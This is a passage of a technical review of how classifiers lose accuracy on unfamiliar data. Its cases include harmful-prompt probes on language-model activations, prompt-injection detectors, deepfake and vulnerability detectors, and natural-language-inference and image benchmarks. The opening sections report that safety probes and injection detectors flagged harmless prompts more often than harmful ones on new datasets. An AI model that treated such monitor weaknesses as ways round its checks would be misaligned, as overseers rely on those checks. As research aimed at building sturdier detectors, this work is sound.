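| Language model and harmful training set | Harmless prompts flagged (Dolly) | Harmful prompts flagged (HarmBench) | Harmful prompts flagged (AdvBench) |
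|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The Llama-3.1-70B probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts but only 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Moving the threshold could not have fully corrected this, because the probe scored some harmless prompts higher than nearly all of AdvBench. Five of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of either harmful set.

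Averaging a probe's accuracy on Dolly with its accuracy on one of the harmful sets gives between 45% and 64%, where 50% is chance. At the threshold the researchers used, every probe therefore lost at least 72% of its above-chance accuracy. They did not publish AUCs for the new datasets, so it is unclear how much of that loss a better threshold would have recovered.

When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in the same test sets, so harder data cannot explain the losses. The researchers think the probes had learned patterns of phrasing and particular words, and they tested this by rewriting the prompts.

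More varied training data probably helps. Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, also used the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B and flagged 91% of AdvBench. The better of Wang and colleagues' two probes on that model flagged 42%. Much of the advantage seems to come from training on a similar dataset. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

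*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) also found that a detector could rank prompts well and still classify them poorly at a fixed threshold. No type of detector was best in all the tests. Transformer models performed best on held-out data and on the main set of unfamiliar data, while a simple word-based classifier remained competitive on a set of deliberately difficult harmless prompts.

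### Noise added to a classifier's inputs

A detector that uses a language model's activations may also fail because someone updates the language model. The texts and the correct labels stay the same, but the numbers that represent each text change. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to simulate this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used small Qwen models to turn each of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, into an *embedding*, a list of about 900 or 1,000 numbers. They scaled every embedding to length 1, trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic comments, and added random noise to the test embeddings.

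AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, while the classifier's mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 for 72% of its wrong answers. Monitoring mean confidence alone would have shown only a modest decline.

Sahoo and colleagues describe the noise that caused this as tiny, a turn of about 1° in the direction of the embedding. Their equations imply a much larger change. They add noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate separately, so the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, d:

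length of noise ≈ σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has length 1, so the noise is 60% as long. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the noise turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31°. The stated 1° would be right if the entire noise vector had length 0.02, but the noise in the equations is about thirty times as long.

AUC fell by less than 5% as long as σ stayed below 0.01, which by the same calculation corresponds to a turn of up to 17°. So if the researchers' program followed their equations, the result means that the classifier withstood a considerable disturbance and failed under a very large one.

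The researchers report that AUC also fell to about 0.5 when they added the same fixed vector to every embedding, which does not fit the equations. For a logistic regression, this adds the same amount to every score, so AUC should change only slightly, as a result of rescaling the embeddings to length 1. The program may have differed from the published formula.

The experiment did not include a real model update, and Sahoo and colleagues say that the size of the changes updates cause is unknown. They recommend retraining a detector whenever its language model changes. This is sensible because two versions of a model may represent the same text differently, but the experiment does not show that small updates ruin detectors.

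### Deepfakes from social media

Deepfakes are images, video or audio generated or altered with AI. Detectors have scored nearly perfectly on academic datasets, most of which researchers produced themselves with a limited set of generation methods. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected material that was circulating in 2024. It came from users of a free checking service, TrueMedia.org, and from posts that users of the social network X had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

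The researchers ran nine open-source detectors on the new material and on the test data from each detector's original publication. They then continued training each detector on 60% of the new material and tested it on the other 40%.

| Medium | Detector | AUC, original data | AUC, new data | Relative loss | AUC after training on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 72% | 0.82 |
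| Video | FTCN | 0.87 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.71 |
| Video | Styleflow | 0.95 | 0.51 | 98% | 0.56 |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 114% | 0.91 |
| Audio | RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 94% | 0.88 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 84% | 0.92 |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 86% | 0.56 |
| Images | DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 | 96% | 0.56 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 94% | 0.73 |

All nine detectors performed much worse on the new data. Chandra and colleagues summarise the losses as 50% of AUC for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although their table implies about 41% for video. These percentages understate the losses because they measure AUC from zero rather than from 0.5, the score for random guessing. A detector that loses half of a perfect AUC can no longer tell real from fake.

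The new material, both real and fake, was probably also harder than usual, because people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves. The scores after further training help to separate the effect of this difficulty from failed transfer. For audio, average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.51 and recovered to 0.90, so most of the loss came from a lack of suitable training data. For video, AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.55 and recovered only to 0.70.

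The image detectors recovered least, from an average of 0.54 to 0.62, but they had fewer than 1,200 new images to learn from. The best commercial detector reached an AUC of 0.90 on the images, so it was possible to classify them. The best commercial scores were 0.79 for video and 0.93 for audio. The audio score may be too high, because the labellers had consulted commercial detectors when they could not label a recording from its source.

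New generation methods account for some of the failures. Two of the video detectors were on average 21 points less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the technique behind generators such as OpenAI's Sora, than on other videos. Further training on material that included such videos reduced the gap to 5 points. Language made a smaller difference, but even after further training, the audio detectors were 7 points less accurate on speech in other languages than on English speech.

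These detectors date from 2024 or earlier, but later tests have had similar results. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) lists several of these tests. In one, leading detectors scored close to chance on Chameleon, a set of images that had deceived people.

### Vulnerable code and cleaner labels

Some large losses occur mainly because the first test overstated accuracy and the second is stricter. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained language models to decide whether a function, a self-contained piece of a program, has a security flaw. The seven-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 scored an F1 of 68.3 when trained and tested on BigVul, a widely used dataset. The same trained model scored 3.1 on PrimeVul, which the researchers built to correct BigVul's faults.

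| StarCoder2 | Accuracy | F1 | Flaws found at a false-alarm rate of at most 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3 | 30.9% |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1 | 3.2% |
| Trained and tested on PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1 | 10.4% |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly on PrimeVul's test set, but its F1 score fell sharply. Only 695 of the 25,911 functions in the test set are vulnerable, so a program that never reports a flaw is 97.3% accurate. The published figures imply that StarCoder2 found about 12 of the 695 vulnerable functions and raised about 71 false alarms.

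Flaws are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul, which by itself lowers F1, but not by nearly this much. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on BigVul imply that between 4% and 8% of the functions in that test set are labeled vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul. If the model's error rates on each class had stayed the same, F1 would have fallen from 68 to no lower than about 56. The last column of the table, which does not depend on how common flaws are, shows a relative loss of 91%.

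The difference in labelling is more important. BigVul labels a function vulnerable if it was changed in an update that fixed a known flaw. Programmers often tidy up other code in the same update, so many of these labels are wrong. In a manual check of a sample, only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. Ding and colleagues labelled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one changed or if the official description of the flaw pointed to it, and 86% to 92% of their labels passed the same kind of check.

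BigVul's test set was also easier for a model trained on BigVul. Exact copies of 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test set appear in the training data. Researchers usually split such datasets at random, so functions from a single repair can end up in both the training and test sets. Ding and colleagues removed the copies, kept functions from each repair in the same set, and tested only on code changes made after those in the training data.

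Comparing the BigVul-trained model with one trained on PrimeVul gives an estimate of how much of the loss comes from failed transfer. The BigVul model's F1 fell by 65 points when it was tested on PrimeVul, a difference that Calderon and colleagues call the source drop. Of those points, 50 are the gap between the two models' scores on their own datasets (68.3 and 18.1), and reflect PrimeVul's different labels, stricter split and rarer flaws. The other 15 are the target drop, which is how much worse the BigVul model did on PrimeVul than the model trained on PrimeVul. Measuring the share of flaws found at a fixed false-alarm rate gives almost the same division, with about a quarter of the loss due to failed transfer.

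The published results are not enough to divide the 50 points further. The shortage of vulnerable examples in training does not seem to be the main cause, since UniXcoder, another of the models, still missed around 90% of flaws when those examples were given up to 40 times as much weight. Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul by merging BigVul with three similar datasets and relabelling the result, so it is not a wholly separate source, and part of the measured transfer loss is concept shift.

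Tests on unfamiliar software projects are closer to the leave-one-dataset-out design. *Vulnerability Detection in Popular Programming Languages with Language Models* (2024) cites a finding that models had serious difficulty with projects absent from their training data. The finding comes from work on DiverseVul, one of the datasets merged into PrimeVul. All these scores are for models from 2024 or earlier. PrimeVul is still used, for instance as a test in *SecCodePRM* (2026).

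### Hate speech on different platforms

Researchers have tested hate-speech classifiers across datasets since about 2018. They usually report *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which weights the hateful and ordinary classes equally even when hateful posts are rare. According to the review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), two models each lost more than 30 points in one comparison of Twitter datasets. Swamy and colleagues (2019) trained and tested on every combination of four datasets and found losses of 2 to 30 points.

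A 30-point loss is probably a collapse in most cases. With two equally common classes, always giving the same answer yields a macro-F1 of 0.33, so a classifier that falls from 0.80 to 0.50, for example, loses 64% of its margin over that baseline. A 2-point loss is negligible, and a range this wide within one study suggests that the choice of datasets matters a great deal.

*Towards Weakly-Supervised Hate Speech Classification Across Datasets* (2023) describes a large comparison in which transfer depended on the model as well as the dataset, and a model did well on other datasets only if it did well on its own. In an earlier test, Karan and Šnajder (2018) used only a simple linear classifier, which they trained on each of nine datasets in turn. It did considerably worse on data from other sources.

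Hate speech has no agreed definition, so concept shift is a likely cause of many of these losses. One team may label all abusive posts as hate speech, another may label only attacks on a group, and a third may have separate categories for racism and sexism. *Improving Cross-Domain Hate Speech Generalizability with Emotion Knowledge* (2023) reviews research that traced poor transfer to such incompatible categories. It also lists differing proportions of explicit and implied hatred as a cause. A classifier trained mostly on posts with slurs may miss hostile posts without them.

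Some classifiers also learn to recognise individual users. If a few people wrote most of the hateful posts in a dataset, a random split puts posts by the same people in both the training and test data. The classifier can then score well by recognising their favourite subjects and phrases, much as a probe can by recognising a dataset.

Combining datasets reduces the problem. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, fine-tuned language models on several hate-speech datasets separately and together. Models trained on some datasets generalized to the others much better than the rest did, but training on the combination gave more robust models than even the best single dataset. The advantage remained when they kept the amount of training data fixed, so it came from the variety of the examples, not just their number.

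## Controlled experiments that isolate a misleading cue

A shortcut is only one possible reason a classifier does badly on someone else's dataset. Researchers can test for a suspected shortcut by building examples in which the cue no longer goes with the label. Replacing the names in OntoNotes sentences tested name taggers in this way. Experiments on other tasks have used pairs of sentences that share their words, birds on the wrong background, and objects photographed in unusual positions.

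### How a cue replaces the property

Training reduces a classifier's errors on the source data, so the classifier can learn any cue that helps, even one that has nothing to do with the property the label names. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the classic example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most of camels show sand, so a classifier can learn to use the ground to tell them apart and then mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

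Suppose cows and camels are equally common in the source photographs, and 95% of the animals stand on the expected ground. A classifier that uses only the ground scores 95% on both the training set and held-out source photographs. In the target photographs, only 10% of the animals stand on the expected ground, so the classifier scores 10%. Guessing would score 50%, so the relative loss is (95 − 10) / (95 − 50), or 189%. The loss exceeds 100% because the ground now usually indicates the wrong animal, which puts the classifier below guessing.

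Suppose the classifier can also identify the animal by its shape, but with only 90% accuracy, whatever the ground. Shape and ground disagree in 14% of the source photographs. The ground is right in 9.5% of all source photographs and the shape in 4.5%, so the most accurate rule for the source data uses only the ground, although shape alone would have scored 90% on the target data. If the classifier could identify the animal by shape 99% of the time, shape would be right in most of the disagreements and training would favour it.

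Only the few animals on unexpected ground separate the two cues in the source data. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on the ground and a rule based on perfect judgement of shape would both score 100%, and nothing in the source data would favour either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this *underspecification*, meaning that the same training procedure could produce many classifiers that are equally accurate on the source data but behave differently elsewhere. The paper distinguishes it from a *structural* failure, in which the best classifier for the source data has to use the misleading cue, as it may with the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions.

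### Sentences that share their words

In natural language inference, a classifier takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (*entailment*), contradicts it or leaves it open. MNLI, a common training set for this task, has about 393,000 pairs from several genres. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that classifiers trained on MNLI predict entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis.

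In MNLI this cue usually gives the correct label. Of the 2,419 training pairs with complete overlap, 89% are entailments, and the share is 95% for two narrower versions of the cue. In about half of the 261 exceptions, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A classifier can handle those by using negation as a second cue, without using word order.

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS to break the link between overlap and entailment. It has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. The premise always contains every word of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs are entailments. The misleading half uses the cue in three ways:

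- **Rearranged words.** "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- **An unbroken stretch of the premise.** "The senator near the lawyer danced" does not imply "The lawyer danced".
- **A complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.** "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" does not imply "The actor slept".

The researchers trained four classifiers on MNLI. DA compares words without regard to order, ESIM reads them in sequence, SPINN uses a diagram of each sentence's grammar, and BERT is a pretrained language model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

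| | MNLI | HANS, cue right | Cue misleads: rearranged words | Cue misleads: unbroken stretch | Cue misleads: grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 97 to 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 to 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93 to 96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 to 99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models answered "entailment" to nearly every pair in HANS. BERT's overall accuracy was about 55% on HANS, where random guessing gives 50%, and 84% on MNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. This is a large drop, but the overall HANS figure depends on the decision to make half the pairs misleading, so it does not predict accuracy on natural text. The near-zero scores on the misleading pairs are more informative, because random guessing would give 50% on them.

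HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% on HANS, while an earlier study found human accuracy of 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so difficulty alone does not explain why the classifiers erred almost entirely in one direction.

The classifiers could do better with different training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates, about 8% of the size of MNLI, BERT scored practically 100% on every part of HANS. But it had partly learned the templates. In one run, the researchers left out the templates for clauses that begin with words such as "unless" or "because". BERT was right on all the "unless" pairs, where the sentence does not entail the clause, but on only 3% of the "because" pairs, where it does. The added examples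 had apparently replaced the old shortcut with a new one, that such a clause is never entailed. On misleading pairs of sentences with comparatives, taken from a different study, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

### HANS with large language models

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, repeated the test on eight large language models, using 3,000 HANS pairs for each version of the cue. They prompted the models for answers, with or without three worked MNLI examples, and did not train them on MNLI. The table gives percent accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs and on the misleading HANS pairs.

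| | MNLI | Rearranged words | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, three examples | 83.9 | 99.3 | 71.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, no examples | 56.7 | 83.8 | 58.3 | 40.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, three examples | 61.7 | 38.7 | 23.3 | 9.3 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three examples | 57.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

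GPT-4 (2023) had largely overcome the failure that HANS exposed in BERT, but LLaMA2-Chat-70B had not. After seeing three examples, LLaMA2-Chat-70B answered "entailment" to at least 96% of the misleading pairs, while its accuracy on MNLI stayed at 58%, so it was not giving that answer to everything. Three random examples could hardly have taught it the cue, so they probably brought out a tendency it already had. When the examples also explained the reasoning, its scores on the misleading pairs rose to between 38% and 66%.

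A model can score low on HANS without using this shortcut. ChatGLM3-6B, the smallest model in the test, scored 0% on the misleading pairs and 100% on the others when given examples. But it scored only 36% on the balanced MNLI sample, about the same as a program that always answers "entailment", so it may have been answering "entailment" regardless of the sentences.

### Birds on the wrong background

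HANS changed only the test data. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) also controlled the training data. They built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on either background.

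They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, to tell waterbirds from landbirds and measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of bird and background. Their average weights each combination by its share of the training data, so it estimates accuracy on an ordinary held-out test. The last row below gives the calculated accuracy of a classifier that uses only the background and always identifies it correctly.

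| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the network fits every example | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, with a strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, until the network fits every example | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, with a strong penalty on large weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |
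| Background only | 95% | 0% |

The network whose training was stopped early behaved much like the background-only classifier. With longer training, it labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the test images from the worst combination of bird and background. It must have memorised some of the exceptions without learning what they had in common.

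Waterbirds make up only about 23% of the training images, so a bias toward answering "landbird" could also lower accuracy for waterbirds on land. This bias cannot explain the whole pattern, because a program that always answered "landbird" would average about 77%, far below any of the networks.

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) is the remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied. Ordinary training minimises the average error measure, or loss, over all the examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

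ordinary training: minimise Σ₉ (share of group g) × (average loss in g)

group DRO: minimise the largest average loss in any group g

Under ordinary training, a group with 1% of the images contributes about 1% of the total loss, so the network can neglect that group and still reach a low loss. Group DRO prevents this, but it had less effect when the network fitted every training example, because the loss was then close to zero in every group and both goals were satisfied. It worked best when early stopping or a penalty prevented a perfect fit. Group DRO also requires researchers to identify the misleading cue in advance and label every training example for it.

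The protection these remedies offer may be narrow. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) retested several of them on Waterbirds after changing the mix of species within the rare combinations. Most became notably less accurate on the worst combination. PDE, which had done slightly better than the paper's own method on the original data, fell by about 35%. The paper's own method held up, but its developers designed the new test around the kind of change it handles.

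*SpurLens* (2025) tested language models that can read images on Waterbirds and found significant gaps between the combinations of bird and background in every model tested. These models had not been trained on the Waterbirds images, so they learned any link between birds and backgrounds elsewhere. According to the paper, the result may not apply well to ordinary photographs, because a bird pasted onto a new background may confuse a model simply by looking artificial.

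### Whether networks prefer simple cues

In Waterbirds, the bird perfectly predicts the label, while the background predicts it correctly only 95% of the time, so a classifier would be most accurate if it used the bird. Early in training, however, ResNet-50 relied mostly on the background, which suggests that the background was easier to learn. Researchers often call this preference for easier features *simplicity bias*.

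Sagawa and colleagues saw a similar effect in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men. A network trained to recognise blond hair was 25.0% accurate on the worst combination of hair colour and gender when training stopped early, and 41.1% when it continued. They did not see the effect in MNLI, where BERT's accuracy on the worst group, defined by label and the presence of negation words, was 66.0% with early stopping and 65.7% without it.

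On HANS, ESIM and BERT both used a simpler cue even though they had access to the relevant information. ESIM processes words in order, yet it did no better than DA, which ignores order. Earlier work had found that BERT can distinguish a sentence's subject from its object, since it can choose the right verb form, but its accuracy was 0% when a hypothesis swapped the two.

These results do not measure simplicity independently, so "simple" may only mean "what the network learned first". ResNet-50 had also been trained on other photographs beforehand, which may have made backgrounds easy for it to recognise. McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failures mostly to MNLI, which has too few examples that contradict the cue. The worked example at the start shows that a classifier with no preference for simplicity can still rely on a strong enough cue over the real property, if it cannot yet detect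 that property well.

### Objects in unusual positions

ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, tests several cues at once. Photographs in most collections tend to show an object the usual way up and in its usual place, whereas ObjectNet varies the background, rotation and viewpoint. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so researchers can evaluate ImageNet-trained networks on those classes without further training.

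D'Amour and colleagues tested two networks on these classes. ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet. BiT, which was close to the state of the art in 2020, had first been trained on about 300 million other images.

| | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 25.9% | 66% |
| BiT | 86.2% | 52.0% | 40% |

ResNet-50's accuracy collapsed, falling far more than accuracy did on ImageNetV2, where researchers tried to reproduce the original photographs and even AlexNet lost only 22%. BiT lost less than ResNet-50, so more varied training images probably helped, though BiT is also a larger network.

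The losses on ObjectNet may be somewhat overstated, because the ImageNet scores cover all 1,000 classes and the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet seem to be harder than average. Two ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the random numbers used in training gave different answers for 16% of all ImageNet images, but for 25% of those in the shared classes. ObjectNet also changes background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the effect of each can't be determined from the total loss. This makes it a less precise experiment than HANS or Waterbirds, but it uses real photographs, while HANS uses generated sentences and Waterbirds uses composite images.

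### Equally accurate models with different failures

A classifier's training starts from partly random settings and uses the examples in random order. Developers generally consider this randomness unimportant, because the resulting classifiers score almost the same on held-out data.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT model on MNLI 100 times, varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs with rearranged words and a misleading cue, they scored between 5% and 55%. On pairs that only swap subject and object, they scored between 0% and 66%. The 16% score for BERT in the earlier table comes from one run, and another run could have scored much higher or lower.

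*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two kinds of network among the 100, one that made some use of sentence structure and one that treated a sentence much like an unordered bag of words. The paper cites a finding that the two kinds occupy separate basins of the loss surface, which is the training error plotted against every possible setting of the network's weights. Moving between basins would mean passing through settings with higher error, so a little more of the same training probably would not turn one kind into the other.

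D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification in terms of F*, the set of all classifiers that a training procedure could return with nearly the best possible error on the source data. Members of F* all score about equally well on a held-out test from that source, so the test can't be used to choose among them. To see how much the members differ, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT with different random seeds, then tested them on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of artificially degraded ImageNet pictures. The figures are average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in percentage points.

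| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

ResNet-50's accuracy varied about 24 times as much between runs on pixelated images as on clean ones, and a run's clean accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on pixelated images. Accuracy varied little between runs on ObjectNet, where two ResNet-50 networks disagreed on half of the images but had nearly the same overall accuracy.

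Underspecification therefore explains the spread on HANS well, but not the loss on ObjectNet. The ResNet-50 runs all lost about 50 points there and the BiT runs about 34, so a different random seed would not have prevented the loss. However, varying the seed samples only a small part of F*. A different network design or source of pretraining data could produce a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy and a very different ObjectNet score.

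### Old failures and current models

Most of the experiments above used networks that are several generations old. Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), objects that researchers often cite such results as if they described language models in general, without naming the system that failed. His main example is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang used a simple program to add distracting sentences to reading-comprehension test passages. The additions fooled many of the best systems but not people. Bowman compares the best system in that experiment with two later ones. The scores are F1, and two variants of the program produced the altered versions.

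| | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT-Base (2018) | XLNet-Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, first variant | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Altered, second variant | 50 | 72 | 77 |

ReasoNet lost 52% of its score on the first variant, while XLNet lost 22%. Yet papers from 2020 and later still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current" systems. Bowman also looked at ten analysis papers from a 2021 conference and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019. A reader who compares the newest models' successes with published failures is therefore often comparing different generations of models. Bowman points out that developers deliberately carry successes over to the next generation and try to remove failures.

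He also warns about test sets made up of examples that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero on them however good it is, and similar models will do badly too. This criticism applies less to HANS, whose designers wrote the templates to test a hypothesis and did not select pairs based on the classifiers' answers.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* proposes that anyone reporting a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The model that failed on HANS was BERT, which was state of the art in 2019, though GPT-4 later did far better. HANS was designed to catch classifiers that rely on overlap.

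Researchers keep finding other shortcuts in newer models, which is the reply to Bowman. Yuan and colleagues added irrelevant truths such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses of ordinary MNLI pairs, which doesn't change the correct answer. The accuracy of GPT-4, which scored 100% on rearranged words, fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The relative loss was 60%, or 32% when the prompt contained worked examples with step-by-step reasoning.

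Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for shortcuts in eight newer language models. They removed every noun from pairs of sentences, which leaves many pairs that people cannot label. But in MNLI, a hypothesis containing "never" is still more likely to be a contradiction, whatever its topic. They compared the results with those on ANLI, a similar dataset that has fewer such cues because its creators asked people to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that remained without nouns, or 100% minus the relative loss.

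| | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

Memorization of MNLI from pretraining text does not seem to explain the results. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched pretraining text published by OLMo's developers and found about 71% of the premises from the first two rounds of ANLI but only 21% of those from MNLI. If memorization explained the results, OLMo should have done better on ANLI than on MNLI. They also created 368 new pairs from recent text that none of the models could have seen. All eight models kept more of their accuracy on pairs written in the style of MNLI than on pairs written without its usual cues.

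This is good evidence that the cues are still in MNLI and that current models can use them when little else is left. It is weaker evidence that the models depend on them when given the whole sentence, because guessing from "never" is reasonable when the nouns are missing. Showing dependence would take a test like HANS, in which the sentence is complete and the cue suggests the wrong label.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the group that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. It may rely less on the cues, or reasoning may help it reconstruct what is missing. Its scores come from only 400 pairs per task, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis advise interpreting them cautiously.

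## Classifiers moved to new hospitals and new camera sites

HANS and Waterbirds change one cue and keep the rest of the task fixed. When a hospital adopts a classifier trained elsewhere, the patients, machines and habits of recording a diagnosis all change at once. Tests at new sites measure the accuracy loss that users would see, but they rarely identify its cause. The best-documented cases come from hospitals and wildlife cameras.

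### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used the Indiana X-rays only for testing.

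| Training site | New site | AUC, training site | AUC, new site | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.750 | 0.695 | 22% |
| NIH | Indiana | 0.750 | 0.725 | 10% |
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.802 | 0.717 | 28% |
| Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.802 | 0.756 | 15% |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | Indiana | 0.931 | 0.815 | 27% |

None of these losses is a collapse, and the two single-site networks' losses in Indiana could be due to chance. But Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, so the test could easily have missed a real loss.

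Because NIH and Mount Sinai each had their own network, the scores can also be used to roughly separate the effect of harder data from that of failed transfer. At Mount Sinai, the NIH network's AUC was 0.055 lower than at NIH and 0.107 lower than the Mount Sinai network's. At NIH, the Mount Sinai network's AUC was 0.085 lower than at Mount Sinai but only 0.033 lower than the NIH network's. Averaged over the two directions, the network trained at the other hospital had an AUC 0.07 lower than the local network's.

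The network trained on both hospitals had the highest AUC of the three in Indiana. Its loss there appears large because its AUC of 0.931 on the combined test set is misleadingly high. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.733 at NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the single-site networks. Pneumonia appears in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a program that ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, reaches an AUC of 0.861.

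Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of images from the NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped, but they were not necessary. When a sample of NIH images was divided into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 regions, on average.

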